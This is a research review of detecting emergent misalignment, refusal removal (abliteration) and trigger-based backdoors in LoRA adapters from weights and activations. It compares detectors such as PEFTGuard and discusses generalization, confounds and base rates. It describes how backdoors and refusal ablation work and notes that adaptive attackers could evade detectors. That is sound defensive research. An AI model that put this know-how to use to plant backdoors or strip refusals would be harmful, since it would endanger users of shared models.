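Language models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice sometimes start to give dangerous answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this effect while adapters were training.

Nghiem and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They asked the model unrelated questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. They trained the detectors on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three others.

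Their own detector runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activation has moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. For comparison, they tried two detectors that use only the size of the adapter's updates.

| Input | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | Safe checkpoints flagged (of 251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One norm for the whole adapter | 0.760 | 109 | 42 |
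| A norm for each layer | 0.937 | 37 | 27 |
| Activations, seven traits | 0.989 | 4 | 5 |

The per-layer norms did surprisingly well, given that they are only a few dozen numbers and contain no information about direction. But misalignment develops during training, and the norms usually grow during training too, so a detector can gain a lot by telling early checkpoints from late ones. One of the three test datasets also turned out to be harmless for these models and moved their activations very little, so its adapters may have had small updates as well.

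As a control, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to every prompt in a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then trained pairs of adapters with the same prompts and settings, one on the dangerous answers and one on the harmless ones. The final adapters gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time after dangerous training and less than 0.5% of the time after harmless training. The activation detector missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. These pairs would also be a good test for weight-based detectors, because both adapters in a pair have the same training length, method and prompts. The test could show whether a detector that uses directions, such as GL-net, improves on using the norms alone.

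### Removed refusals

Another way to make a model comply with harmful requests is to remove its ability to refuse. One technique, abliteration, finds a direction in the activations that is linked to refusal and removes it from the outputs of the model's weight matrices. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests whether this change can be detected by comparing a model's weights with the original's. The tests used complete models rather than adapters, and work on detecting refusal removal from adapter weights alone is hard to find.

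If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the basic technique changes a matrix W by −rrᵀW. This change has rank 1. Hurtado therefore measures what fraction of the change lies in its strongest component,

σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and averages this over matrices in the middle layers. The fraction is 1 for a change of rank 1 and is the reciprocal of the stable rank that Paul used.

This measure separated 57 models without refusals from 37 harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.90. To test it on unfamiliar models, Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied it to another. The measure detected 72% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Adding an activation signal, which measures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless prompts, raised the AUROC to 0.95 and detection to 90%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 11%.

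Even the combined version would mostly flag harmless models if altered ones were rare. If ten of 1,000 models had lost their refusals, it would on average find nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 109 others. These rates are uncertain, with a range of 3% to 22% for false alarms.

The weight measure responds to any low-rank change. Hurtado points out that it does not distinguish removing refusals from reinforcing them, because reversing the sign of a change leaves the fraction the same. None of the 37 harmless variants had strengthened refusals, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than reported in a collection that includes such models. The activation signal makes the combined detector specific to refusal.

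Paul also argues that weights and activations provide independent evidence, because the output directions of the updates were nearly perpendicular to the activation directions that separated the two DPO groups (the largest cosine similarity was about 0.1). But the output of a query or value matrix has its own coordinates, which have no fixed relation to those of the hidden states it receives, so we would expect low similarity whether or not the evidence is independent. The gain from combining the two signals in Hurtado's test is more convincing evidence of independence. The age-screening researchers found a similar gain on their seven kinds of subject when they combined u₁ with an activation method. The two methods had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.986 separately, and at least 0.993 together.

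Hurtado's weight measure would probably work less well on adapters, because every adapter update has low rank by design. At rank 8, the strongest component always holds at least an eighth of the total. At rank 1 it holds all of it, so even a harmless adapter for writing poetry would get the highest possible score.

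## Can a backdoor be found without knowing its trigger?

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or an odd phrase. An adapter can therefore have a backdoor even if the model responds harmlessly to every prompt a tester tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, far too many to try.

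Testing the adapter on its normal task doesn't reveal a backdoor either, because whoever made the backdoor wants people to use the adapter and so has good reason to keep its ordinary performance high. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained 250 harmless adapters and 1,000 backdoored ones to classify film reviews. The harmless adapters averaged 97.0% accuracy, and the four groups of backdoored ones averaged between 96.0% and 97.3%.

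A guess close to the trigger is sometimes enough to find a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran adapters on a fixed list of phrases and looked for unusual answers. The test perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones when the list included phrases that shared words with the trigger. Without such phrases, it missed several backdoored adapters.

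The adapter weights, however, must contain whatever responds to the trigger, because the base model is frozen and has no backdoor. Take the update from the earlier worked example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the first number in the layer's input is zero for ordinary prompts and nonzero only when the trigger is present. Ordinary prompts then reveal only the component with singular value 1, but the singular value decomposition also shows the hidden component, which has singular value 2.

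In a real model, a trigger shares directions with ordinary text, and the response to it may be spread over many matrices. Harmless adapters also have strong components, and the decomposition doesn't show which components are unwanted. A detector therefore needs more than the decomposition to tell backdoored adapters from harmless ones.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each adapter in 20 numbers. By their description, the adapters have rank 16 and change only the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention part of layer 21. For each of these four updates, they compute five statistics:

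- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the norm
- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, after dividing each by their sum
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance

Kurtosis is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For the diagonal matrix above, the five statistics are 2, 2.24, 0.67, 0.64 and 4.5.

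All five statistics depend only on the update, so reparameterization doesn't change them. Doubling the update doubles σ₁ and the norm and leaves the other three unchanged. Four of the five depend only on the singular values, while kurtosis also depends on how the large entries are distributed over the rows and columns.

The method is based on the idea that a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, which is much simpler than answering questions or writing code. A single strong component could be enough for such a link. In that case, a backdoored adapter would have a higher concentration and a lower entropy than a harmless one.

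Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a logistic regression classifier for each of three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 3 billion weights each. They fitted each classifier and its threshold to 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each kind. All three classifiers were 100% accurate. After setting some adapters aside to choose the threshold, they had 20 training adapters per feature, which makes this result much stronger evidence than the perfect scores in Paul's study. But with only 50 benign test adapters per model, a classifier's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%.

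They also measured how well each statistic works alone. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the four matrices.

| Base model | σ₁ | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size are the weakest, so the classifiers can't have worked just by picking out larger updates. The table is less clear about the claimed signature. The direction of a difference can vary between models, so the team reported the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. A score of 0.82 for entropy could therefore mean that poisoned adapters had either lower or higher entropy. On Llama, by far the best statistic was kurtosis, which doesn't measure how concentrated the singular values are.

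Another of their experiments connects the weights to the backdoor more directly. For the Llama adapters, they took the leading output direction of the attention output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. The attacker's chosen output was practically never on the list for benign adapters. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, it ranked about fifth on average, and at 3% it ranked about tenth. At 1%, it was nearly always missing. A difference in learning rate or training length would be unlikely to put that word on the list. But the classifier doesn't use these lists, so they are not evidence about what it detects.

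Every poisoned adapter had one of two triggers, a rare token or a short phrase. The classifier doesn't receive the trigger as input, but it was trained on adapters with the same two triggers it was tested on. The 100% result therefore applies to new adapters with familiar backdoors. Detecting a kind of backdoor that wasn't in the training data is harder.

### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

Sun and colleagues tested this harder case on PADBench, a collection they built of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters that covers several base models, adapter types and attack types. Most settings have 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

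The detector PEFTGuard multiplies out the updates, which makes it invariant to reparameterization, and passes all their entries to a neural network. For a typical Llama-2-7B adapter, this input has 1.07 billion numbers, so a convolutional layer shrinks it before an MLP makes the prediction. Replacing the convolutional layer with simple averages over blocks of entries reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

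On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard was 98.3% to 100% accurate in each of 11 combinations of dataset and attack. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters. The best of four earlier detectors, which runs the model on specially trained queries, reached 88% on film-review adapters and 51% on instruction-following adapters, compared with 99% and 100% for PEFTGuard.

These scores are for attacks that the detector was trained on. For adapters that classify news stories, Sun and colleagues also trained a detector on each of four kinds of attack and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, but the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.97. The detector therefore often gave backdoored adapters higher scores than benign ones, but it put nearly all adapters of both kinds on the same side of its threshold. The benign adapters were the same for all four attacks,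 so the detector presumably classified most of the unfamiliar backdoored adapters as benign.

Training on three kinds of attack together, with a different loss function and an average of three networks, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%. A weight-based detector can therefore work on unfamiliar triggers, provided its training data are varied enough.

### Watching for the trigger in use

The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) doesn't require labelled backdoors, but it does require running the model. It looks for inputs that produce an unusual response along the directions that fine-tuning changed most.

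The method first subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. In every layer, it computes the singular value decomposition of the difference for the attention output matrix and for the last feed-forward matrix, and keeps the 20 leading output directions of each. This gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. While the model handles ordinary requests, the method computes the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction at every token, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. If an input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the method raises an alarm and widens the range to include it. The arbitrary signs of the singular vectors don't matter because the method records both extremes.

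If harmless inputs arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm on that input is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The measured false-alarm rates in the backdoor tests were all below 1%.

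On LoRA adapters with five kinds of backdoor, the method caught every triggered response for four kinds and 67% of them for the fifth. Zhong and Raghunathan think it caught fewer of the fifth kind because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. The method did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

The paper also compares its method with a simpler detector that measures only how much fine-tuning changes the activations. On five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, the simpler detector caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The paper's method caught 99% to 100% at a false-alarm rate below 2%, so using the directions helps.

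In one of the five models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This is good evidence that the direction was connected to the trigger rather than to harmful requests in general.

The method can only react once someone uses the trigger, so it can protect a running service but can't show that an adapter is safe before anyone downloads it. It would also have to monitor different matrices if the adapter changes only the query and value matrices, as most of those in the original LoRA paper do, because such an adapter leaves both of the monitored matrices unchanged.

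### One number for the whole adapter

Besides probing with phrases, Lelle tested whether a single statistic could reveal a backdoor without running the model. Each rank-16 adapter changes seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, for a total of 196 updates. Lelle divided the norm of each update by √(nm) to adjust for matrix size, then computed the standard deviation of the 196 results. All 30 poisoned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones.

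| Method | What it examines | Needs labelled backdoored adapters | Runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 20 statistics from one layer | Yes | No |
| PEFTGuard | All entries of the updates | Yes | No |
| Lelle, norm spread | One statistic from 196 updates | Only to choose the statistic | No |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Activations along leading output directions | No | Yes |

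Sun and colleagues also tested PEFTGuard against attackers who knew how it worked. These attackers could evade it, but doing so usually weakened the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker was unaware of their detector.

Lelle compared 19 statistics. The average norm of the feed-forward updates had an AUC of 0.992, and the average norm of all the updates had an AUC of 0.983. Like the best statistic, both depend only on the update. The logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the two factors, ‖U‖/‖V‖, had an AUC of 0.867, but it is not invariant, since doubling U and halving V leaves the update unchanged and multiplies the ratio by four. In a file that nobody has rescaled, the ratio, like the norm of U alone, probably mostly measures how much training took place.

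The separation is perfect but narrow. The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the lowest poisoned adapter was at 1.062. Based on the published figures, this gap is about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread. The threshold is the highest of the four clean values, so a fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one in five chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm.

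### Did the two groups train in the same way?

Any difference in how researchers trained the benign and backdoored adapters can help a classifier separate them. The Imagenette results showed how easily this can happen, since singular values alone were enough to estimate roughly how many different images an adapter had trained on.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use "matched" to mean only that their collection has the same composition for all three base models. They trained the benign adapters on eight datasets, including general instructions, maths problems and code. For the poisoned adapters, they report the trigger types and the share of poisoned examples, but not the underlying task. They don't report the number of steps or the learning rate for either group. If the poisoned adapters were all trained on one dataset, or were trained for longer than the benign ones, the classifier could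 have reached 100% by detecting that difference. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis have the same problem as the norm, because the variety of the data and the length of training can affect the shape of an update as well as its size.

In PADBench, the benign and backdoored adapters for each setting have the same base model, adapter type and rank, and were trained on samples from the same source dataset. Differences in these therefore can't explain how a detector tells the two groups apart. Sun and colleagues don't report whether the groups were also trained with the same number of steps, learning rate and random seeds.

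PEFTGuard's results on one group of adapters in PADBench suggest that it detects something other than a working backdoor. These adapters used AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, and their trigger worked only 11% of the time on average. A detector trained on other AdaLoRA adapters still classified them with 100% accuracy. It may have detected traces of the poisoned examples, which would be useful for screening, or some other difference between the poisoned and clean adapters.

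Of these three studies, Lelle's has the best-matched comparison. The clean and poisoned adapters shared clean training data, learning rate and number of steps (200), and each group included several seeds. Training length and learning rate therefore cannot explain the higher norms, which suggests that the poisoned examples caused them.

Even here, the norms don't measure whether the backdoor works. Lelle trained three adapters with so few poisoned examples that the trigger succeeded at most 1.7% of the time, the same rate as in a clean adapter. The spread of their norms (1.060, 1.101 and 1.113) was still higher than in any of the four clean adapters. Two of the three also exceeded the average of 1.079 for a group of adapters whose trigger worked about 30% of the time. A few examples that conflict with the rest of the data may raise the norms even if they teach the model nothing lasting. Training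 with the same number of harmless mislabelled examples would test this explanation.

Where the weights change most is also a poor guide to which weights the backdoor depends on. Poisoning raised the average norm most in the gate matrices of the model's feed-forward part (2.9%) and less in its down matrices (1.9%). To find out which matrices mattered, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers with those from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the trigger worked 73% of the time. Replacing the down matrices' outputs reduced this to as little as 3%, compared with 10% for the gate matrices and 47% for the value matrices in the attention part. The experiment used only one poisoned and one clean adapter.

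The choice of random seed can also obscure the effect of poisoning. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the seed affected the norms more than poisoning did, and the AUC fell to about 0.65.

### Two different signatures

The two weight-only studies found that different measures best reveal a backdoor. Concentration and entropy were much more informative than the norm in the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In Lelle's adapters, norms separated poisoned adapters from clean ones almost perfectly, while the measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Entropy in the feed-forward part had an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the theory predicts.

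The choice of benign adapters could explain part of the disagreement. Lelle's adapters were all trained on one task, so a difference of 2% or 3% in the norm is easy to see. Norms probably vary far more among benign adapters from eight datasets, which would hide a difference that small.

The backdoors also differ in what they make the model do. Lelle's makes a classifier choose one of its two usual answers, for which the adapter already has an output direction. The other team's backdoors make the model produce a word unrelated to its task, so training may have to add a new, strong component. If so, low entropy would be a sign of only this second kind of backdoor.

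A trigger doesn't have to be malicious. Image adapters are often trained to respond to a rare word, such as the made-up word "sks" in the prompts that Duszenko and Bielak used, so that users can call up the new subject. A company might train a language adapter to answer in a fixed format whenever a code word appears. Such an adapter links a trigger to a response just as a backdoor does, and its update could well have the same concentrated singular values.

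None of the collections above appears to include harmless adapters of this kind. Adding some, trained with the same data, number of steps, learning rate and seeds as the backdoored ones, would show whether a detector can tell a malicious trigger from a useful one or can only tell whether an adapter has a trigger.

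## Do the predictors work on adapters unlike those they were trained on?

Nearly all the scores so far come from tests on new adapters with the same base model, rank and training code as the adapters the predictor was trained on. An adapter from a public site may differ in all of these. A different rank causes few problems for predictors that work from the whole update. A different base model usually means training a new predictor. Scores also drop sharply when the training data come from a new source.

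### Different ranks

People choose different ranks even for similar tasks on the same base model. Putterman and colleagues therefore trained their networks to predict attributes such as facial hair from the rank-4 celebrity adapters, then tested them on adapters with ranks from 1 to 32. GL-net and the MLP on multiplied-out updates mostly performed well at the new ranks, but both got worse at rank 1.

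Both networks accept adapters of any rank r because they multiply the factors, and the size of the product doesn't depend on r. UVᵀ is always n by m, and GL-net's reduced product is always 32 by 32.

An input of the right shape can still lead to a wrong prediction. The random starting matrix V₀ may explain the drop at rank 1. In the earlier calculation for the first training step, the average response in the best input direction is √r times the typical random response in other directions. This ratio is 5.7 at rank 32, 2 at rank 4 and 1 at rank 1. The calculation is only a rough guide to a full training run, but it is consistent with a drop at rank 1 and none at rank 32.

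The network that used singular values generalized less well. It takes four values per matrix, so the team kept only the four largest from higher-rank adapters and padded lower-rank ones with zeros. A rank-1 adapter then has three zeros for every matrix, a pattern that never occurred in training. This network's accuracy also had little room to fall, because at its own rank it was only five points better than always giving the most common answer.

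PEFTGuard, which also multiplies out the factors, gave a similar result for backdoors. Sun and colleagues trained it on rank-256 adapters, and its accuracy was between 98.7% and 100% at ranks 8 to 128. It fell to 96.0% at rank 2048, but hardly anyone needs a rank that high, since the factors of a 4096 by 4096 matrix would then have as many entries as the matrix itself.

### Different kinds of adapter

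The same detector, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, was also at least 99% accurate on LoRA+, DoRA and QLoRA (which compresses the frozen base model to save memory). But its accuracy on AdaLoRA was 50%, and its AUC was 0.000.

Sun and colleagues call this weak transfer and suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank produces different backdoor patterns. An AUC of zero is stranger than weak transfer, though, because it means the detector separated the two groups perfectly, with their scores reversed.

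The property the detector measures must therefore differ between benign and backdoored adapters of both kinds, but in opposite directions. The triggers in these AdaLoRA adapters rarely worked, so the difference may be a by-product of how the researchers made the two groups. Paul's classifier for harmful training showed a similar reversal on steering adapters. In both cases, someone with a few labelled examples of the new kind could tell that the score should be reversed, but a user with one unfamiliar file could not.

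### Different base models

Han and colleagues trained W2T on celebrity adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on celebrity adapters for version 1.5, all of rank 8. Its AUROC was 89.23%, against 89.30% for a W2T trained on version 1.5. GL-net scored almost as high (89.16%), while the MLP with raw factors was close to chance (52.25%). W2T's F1, averaged equally over attributes, fell a little more, from 50.24% to 48.06%, perhaps because the scores shifted slightly relative to the cut-off without changing the ranking much.

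This case is easy because the two versions have the same architecture and both continue the training of an earlier version, 1.2. Row 17 of a matrix in one version therefore computes nearly the same thing as row 17 of the same matrix in the other, so the directions that W2T or GL-net learned remain useful.

Most pairs of base models have less in common. Llama 3.2 3B has a width of 3,072 and Llama 3.1 8B a width of 4,096, so a matrix Φ trained for one cannot be multiplied by the adapter factors of the other. Models of the same width can also represent the same information along different directions.

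For example, the rank-1 update with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) maps the input ψ = (3, 4) to (25, 50), so its response along φ = (2, −1) is zero. Suppose a second base model works identically but stores its two input numbers and its two output numbers in the opposite order. The equivalent update then has rows (8, 6) and (4, 3). It maps ψ to (48, 24), and its response along φ is 72. The two adapters do the same thing in their own models, but GL-net would receive different numbers from them.

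Both updates have the same singular values, because reordering or rotating the coordinates doesn't change them. This makes spectral features easier to transfer between base models, and their number need not depend on the model's width. But they leave out the directions, which contained most of the information about faces and objects.

Even with spectral features, researchers have trained a separate detector for each base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) fits a new classifier for each of three model families. It presents this as a test of whether its 20-number signature transfers across architectures, but the test shows only that the method works when the classifier is refitted for each family. A shared classifier could have trouble with features whose usefulness varies between families, such as kurtosis, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found much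 more informative for Llama adapters than for Qwen adapters.

Sun and colleagues likewise trained a separate PEFTGuard for each of seven base models, with accuracies from 98.3% to 100%. They also shrank the updates from different models to a common size and trained one detector on all of them. They say it performed well, but they give no figures and say its performance on unfamiliar models needs more research. Shrinking an update like an image seems unpromising, because neighbouring rows have no particular relation to each other, and averaging over blocks of entries had already failed on a single base model.

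Putterman and colleagues leave transfer between base models to future work. One possible approach is to translate directions into something different models share. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this in part when they listed the tokens that an update's leading output direction favoured. A list of words means much the same for Llama and Qwen, but this approach works only for matrices whose outputs can be read as words.

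### Different training data

A predictor may also fail on adapters for the same base model if their training data come from a new source. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tests for this problem. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, using two random seeds for each of 18 public datasets. The datasets cover five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. The classifier predicted each adapter's domain after training only on adapters for the other 17 datasets.

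All but one of the 36 runs used 1.5 million tokens, and all had the same rank and learning rate, so differences in the amount of training can't explain the results. Rane also fixed the prompts, the data splits and the scoring program before training any adapters.

The study compares three levels of access to a fine-tuned model:

- **Weights.** 48 statistics of the updates, including norms, average singular values and the share of the total norm in each layer.
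- **Activations.** 78 statistics of the numbers inside the model while it processes 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine."
- **Outputs.** 455 numbers computed from the model's answers to the same prompts, most of them an average sentence embedding, which represents the meaning of the text.

| Access | Domain of an unseen dataset | 95% interval | Dataset recognised from its other seed |
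|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 41.7% | 19.4–63.9% | 100% |
| Activations | 61.1% | 41.7–80.6% | 100% |
| Outputs | 63.9% | 41.7–86.1% | 94.4% |
| Chance | 20% | | 5.6% |

The last column shows that an easier test would have been misleading. Using the weight statistics, the classifier always identified the dataset when it had trained on another adapter for that dataset, but it identified the domain of a new dataset less than half the time. An early version of the study scored 100% on domains, but Rane found that the classifier was only recognising datasets from its training data.

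The weight statistics still identified every dataset when Rane trained a third adapter on a new sample of each dataset's text. They must therefore reflect features shared across the whole dataset, not just particular examples. These features could be the dataset's format or typical answer length, which may differ between datasets in the same domain.

The intervals in the table come from resampling whole datasets, because two adapters trained on the same data are not independent. The interval for weights includes chance, so Rane does not treat that result as established. Chance, at 20%, is a fair standard and a higher bar than always naming the most common domain in the training set. A classifier that did that would never be right, because leaving out a dataset makes its own domain less common.

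The classifier also had few datasets from each domain to learn from. When the unseen dataset was in mathematics, for example, the training set contained only two other mathematics datasets. A low score could therefore mean either that the weights contain little information about the domain or that two or three datasets are too few to learn what a domain's datasets have in common.

We can't infer from this result how well GL-net or W2T would do, because none of the 48 statistics uses the directions of the updates. Rane suggests adding directions next. Using them helped a great deal on images, but on text GL-net had only limited success even with familiar sources.

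The weight statistics were even less reliable when the rank changed along with the dataset. Rane trained ten more adapters, at ranks 8 and 64, and tested whether classifiers trained only on rank-16 adapters for other datasets could identify their domains. The classifier that used weight statistics got three of the ten right, the one that used activations got six, and the one that used outputs got eight. The weight classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters "medical", presumably because the larger rank changed their norms and singular values. Even when its training set included rank-16 adapters for the same datasets, it got only four of the ten right.

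### What does running the model add?

In Rane's main test, running the model raised the number of correctly predicted domains from 15 out of 36 to 22 with activations and 23 with outputs. The last two scores are practically equal, but the predictor often confused medicine with creative writing when it used activations, and more often confused code with mathematics when it used outputs. Outputs worked just as well after Rane removed the features that require the model's token probabilities, so anyone who can send prompts to a model and read its answers could run this test.

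Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, found a larger advantage for running the model. Their method runs the base and fine-tuned models on five versions of an instruction with no real content, such as "Please provide a response," and subtracts the base model's final activations from the fine-tuned model's for each version. The average of the five differences is a vector that represents the fine-tune.

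They trained 15 adapters for each of three base models with 7 to 9 billion weights, three adapters in each of five domains. They then measured how well the domains formed separate clusters, using the silhouette score

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an adapter's average distance to others in its own domain, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other domain. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the adapter is closer to another domain than to its own.

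| Representation | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Flattened raw factors | −0.043 |
| Mask of the 1% of weights that changed most | 0.190 |
| Sentence embeddings of the outputs | 0.087 |
| Delta Activations | 0.614 |

The gap between the first and last rows overstates how much running the model helps. Flattened factors depend on the arbitrary choice of R and on the random V₀. The mask depends only on the update and scored much better, although it records only where the large changes are, not their direction or sign. The comparison does not include the cosine similarity of the updates or a trained network such as GL-net.

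Xu and colleagues also used only one dataset per domain and split each dataset into three parts. The adapters could therefore have clustered by dataset rather than by domain, and Rane found datasets much easier to recognise than domains. The test by Xu and colleagues doesn't show that adapters trained on a new medical dataset would be close to those trained on the old one.

Outputs formed poor clusters in one study but gave the best predictions in the other. Rane thinks this is because domain is not the main way the outputs vary. A trained classifier can pick out the variation related to domain, while a clustering score reflects all of the variation. This explanation is plausible, since the same sentence-embedding model on its own reached 61.1% in Rane's test.

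Activations don't solve the problem of different base models either, because their coordinates differ from model to model. Xu and colleagues propose a variant, Delta Meaning, that measures how fine-tuning changes the probability of various continuations of a prompt. These probabilities mean the same thing for every model, so fine-tunes of different base models could be represented in one space. But the variant separated domains less well, with a silhouette score of 0.20 even within a single base model.

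Neutral prompts are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, for which the weights may still contain evidence.

### Adapters from public sites

Putterman et al., Han et al., Sun et al. and Rane all tested their methods on adapters they had trained themselves. In each collection, the adapters for a given base model usually change the same matrices and were trained with the same code. Xu et al. call it unrealistic to expect such consistency from adapters made by the public.

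The first difficulty is that a downloaded file may not suit the predictor. Most of the search results sampled in *Audit Before You Merge* failed the paper's checks for the intended base model. A screening program would have to make similar checks before using a predictor, and either reject the files that fail or pass them to a predictor for the right model.

Even an adapter for the right base model may change different matrices from the training adapters. If it leaves a matrix alone, its update there is zero, so filling the gap with zeros represents the adapter correctly. But if all the training adapters changed that matrix, the predictor was never trained on zeros there, and its answer may be unreliable. The opposite case, in which an adapter changes matrices that the predictor does not read, is worse for security because an attacker could put the backdoor in those matrices. PEFTGuard was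 100% accurate with each of six choices of attention matrices, but in these tests the training and test adapters changed the same matrices.

The scaling constant α/r is another source of error. Han and colleagues used α = 27 and r = 8 for all their celebrity adapters, so leaving the constant out would rescale every update equally and make little difference. Two adapters on a public site can have identical factors but α values of 8 and 64, which makes the second update eight times as large as the first.

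People also merge adapters. The sum of two updates is

U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ = [U₁ U₂][V₁ V₂]ᵀ

where the brackets place the columns of the factors side by side. Merging two rank-8 adapters in this way gives an adapter of rank up to 16. GL-net and PEFTGuard accept the higher rank, but the mixture may look unlike any adapter in their training data.

Suppose someone averages one harmful update with three harmless ones, all of equal size and at right angles to each other. The harmful part shrinks to a quarter of its size, and its cosine similarity with the merged update is 0.5. The merged model may still be dangerous. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived merging with harmless adapters. Han and colleagues state that W2T does not yet address merged adapters or several adapters used at once.

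Training on mixed data causes a related problem, because one part of the data can hide another. Xu and colleagues trained adapters on pairs of datasets and compared each resulting vector with the vectors for the separate datasets. The vector for mathematics and code had a similarity of 0.70 to the mathematics vector but only 0.27 to the code vector. Someone searching for the most similar known adapter would find the mathematics one and could easily miss that the training data also included code.

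A realistic test would use public adapters for one base model, label each by running it, and keep all of an uploader's adapters on the same side of the train-test split. If an uploader's adapters were on both sides, a predictor could do well by recognising that uploader's usual settings.

### When harmful adapters are rare

Laboratory collections also probably contain a far higher proportion of harmful adapters than a public site does. In most of PEFTGuard's tests, half of the adapters have backdoors. Suppose instead that 1 adapter in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

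Among 100,000 adapters, 100 are harmful and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. Catching all 100 harmful adapters would barely change the share of flags that are correct from 9%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Small test sets cannot establish such a low rate. A test with no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters cannot rule out a rate of 6%, at which fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless adapters without a single false alarm. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones on the site, since unfamiliar ranks, layouts or training methods could raise the rate.

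A second check can make a detector with many false alarms useful. If a slower test with the same error rates were run on only the 1,094 flagged adapters, it would flag about 90 harmful adapters and 10 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tend to flag adapters with a harmless trigger word, for instance, the second test will remove far fewer false alarms.
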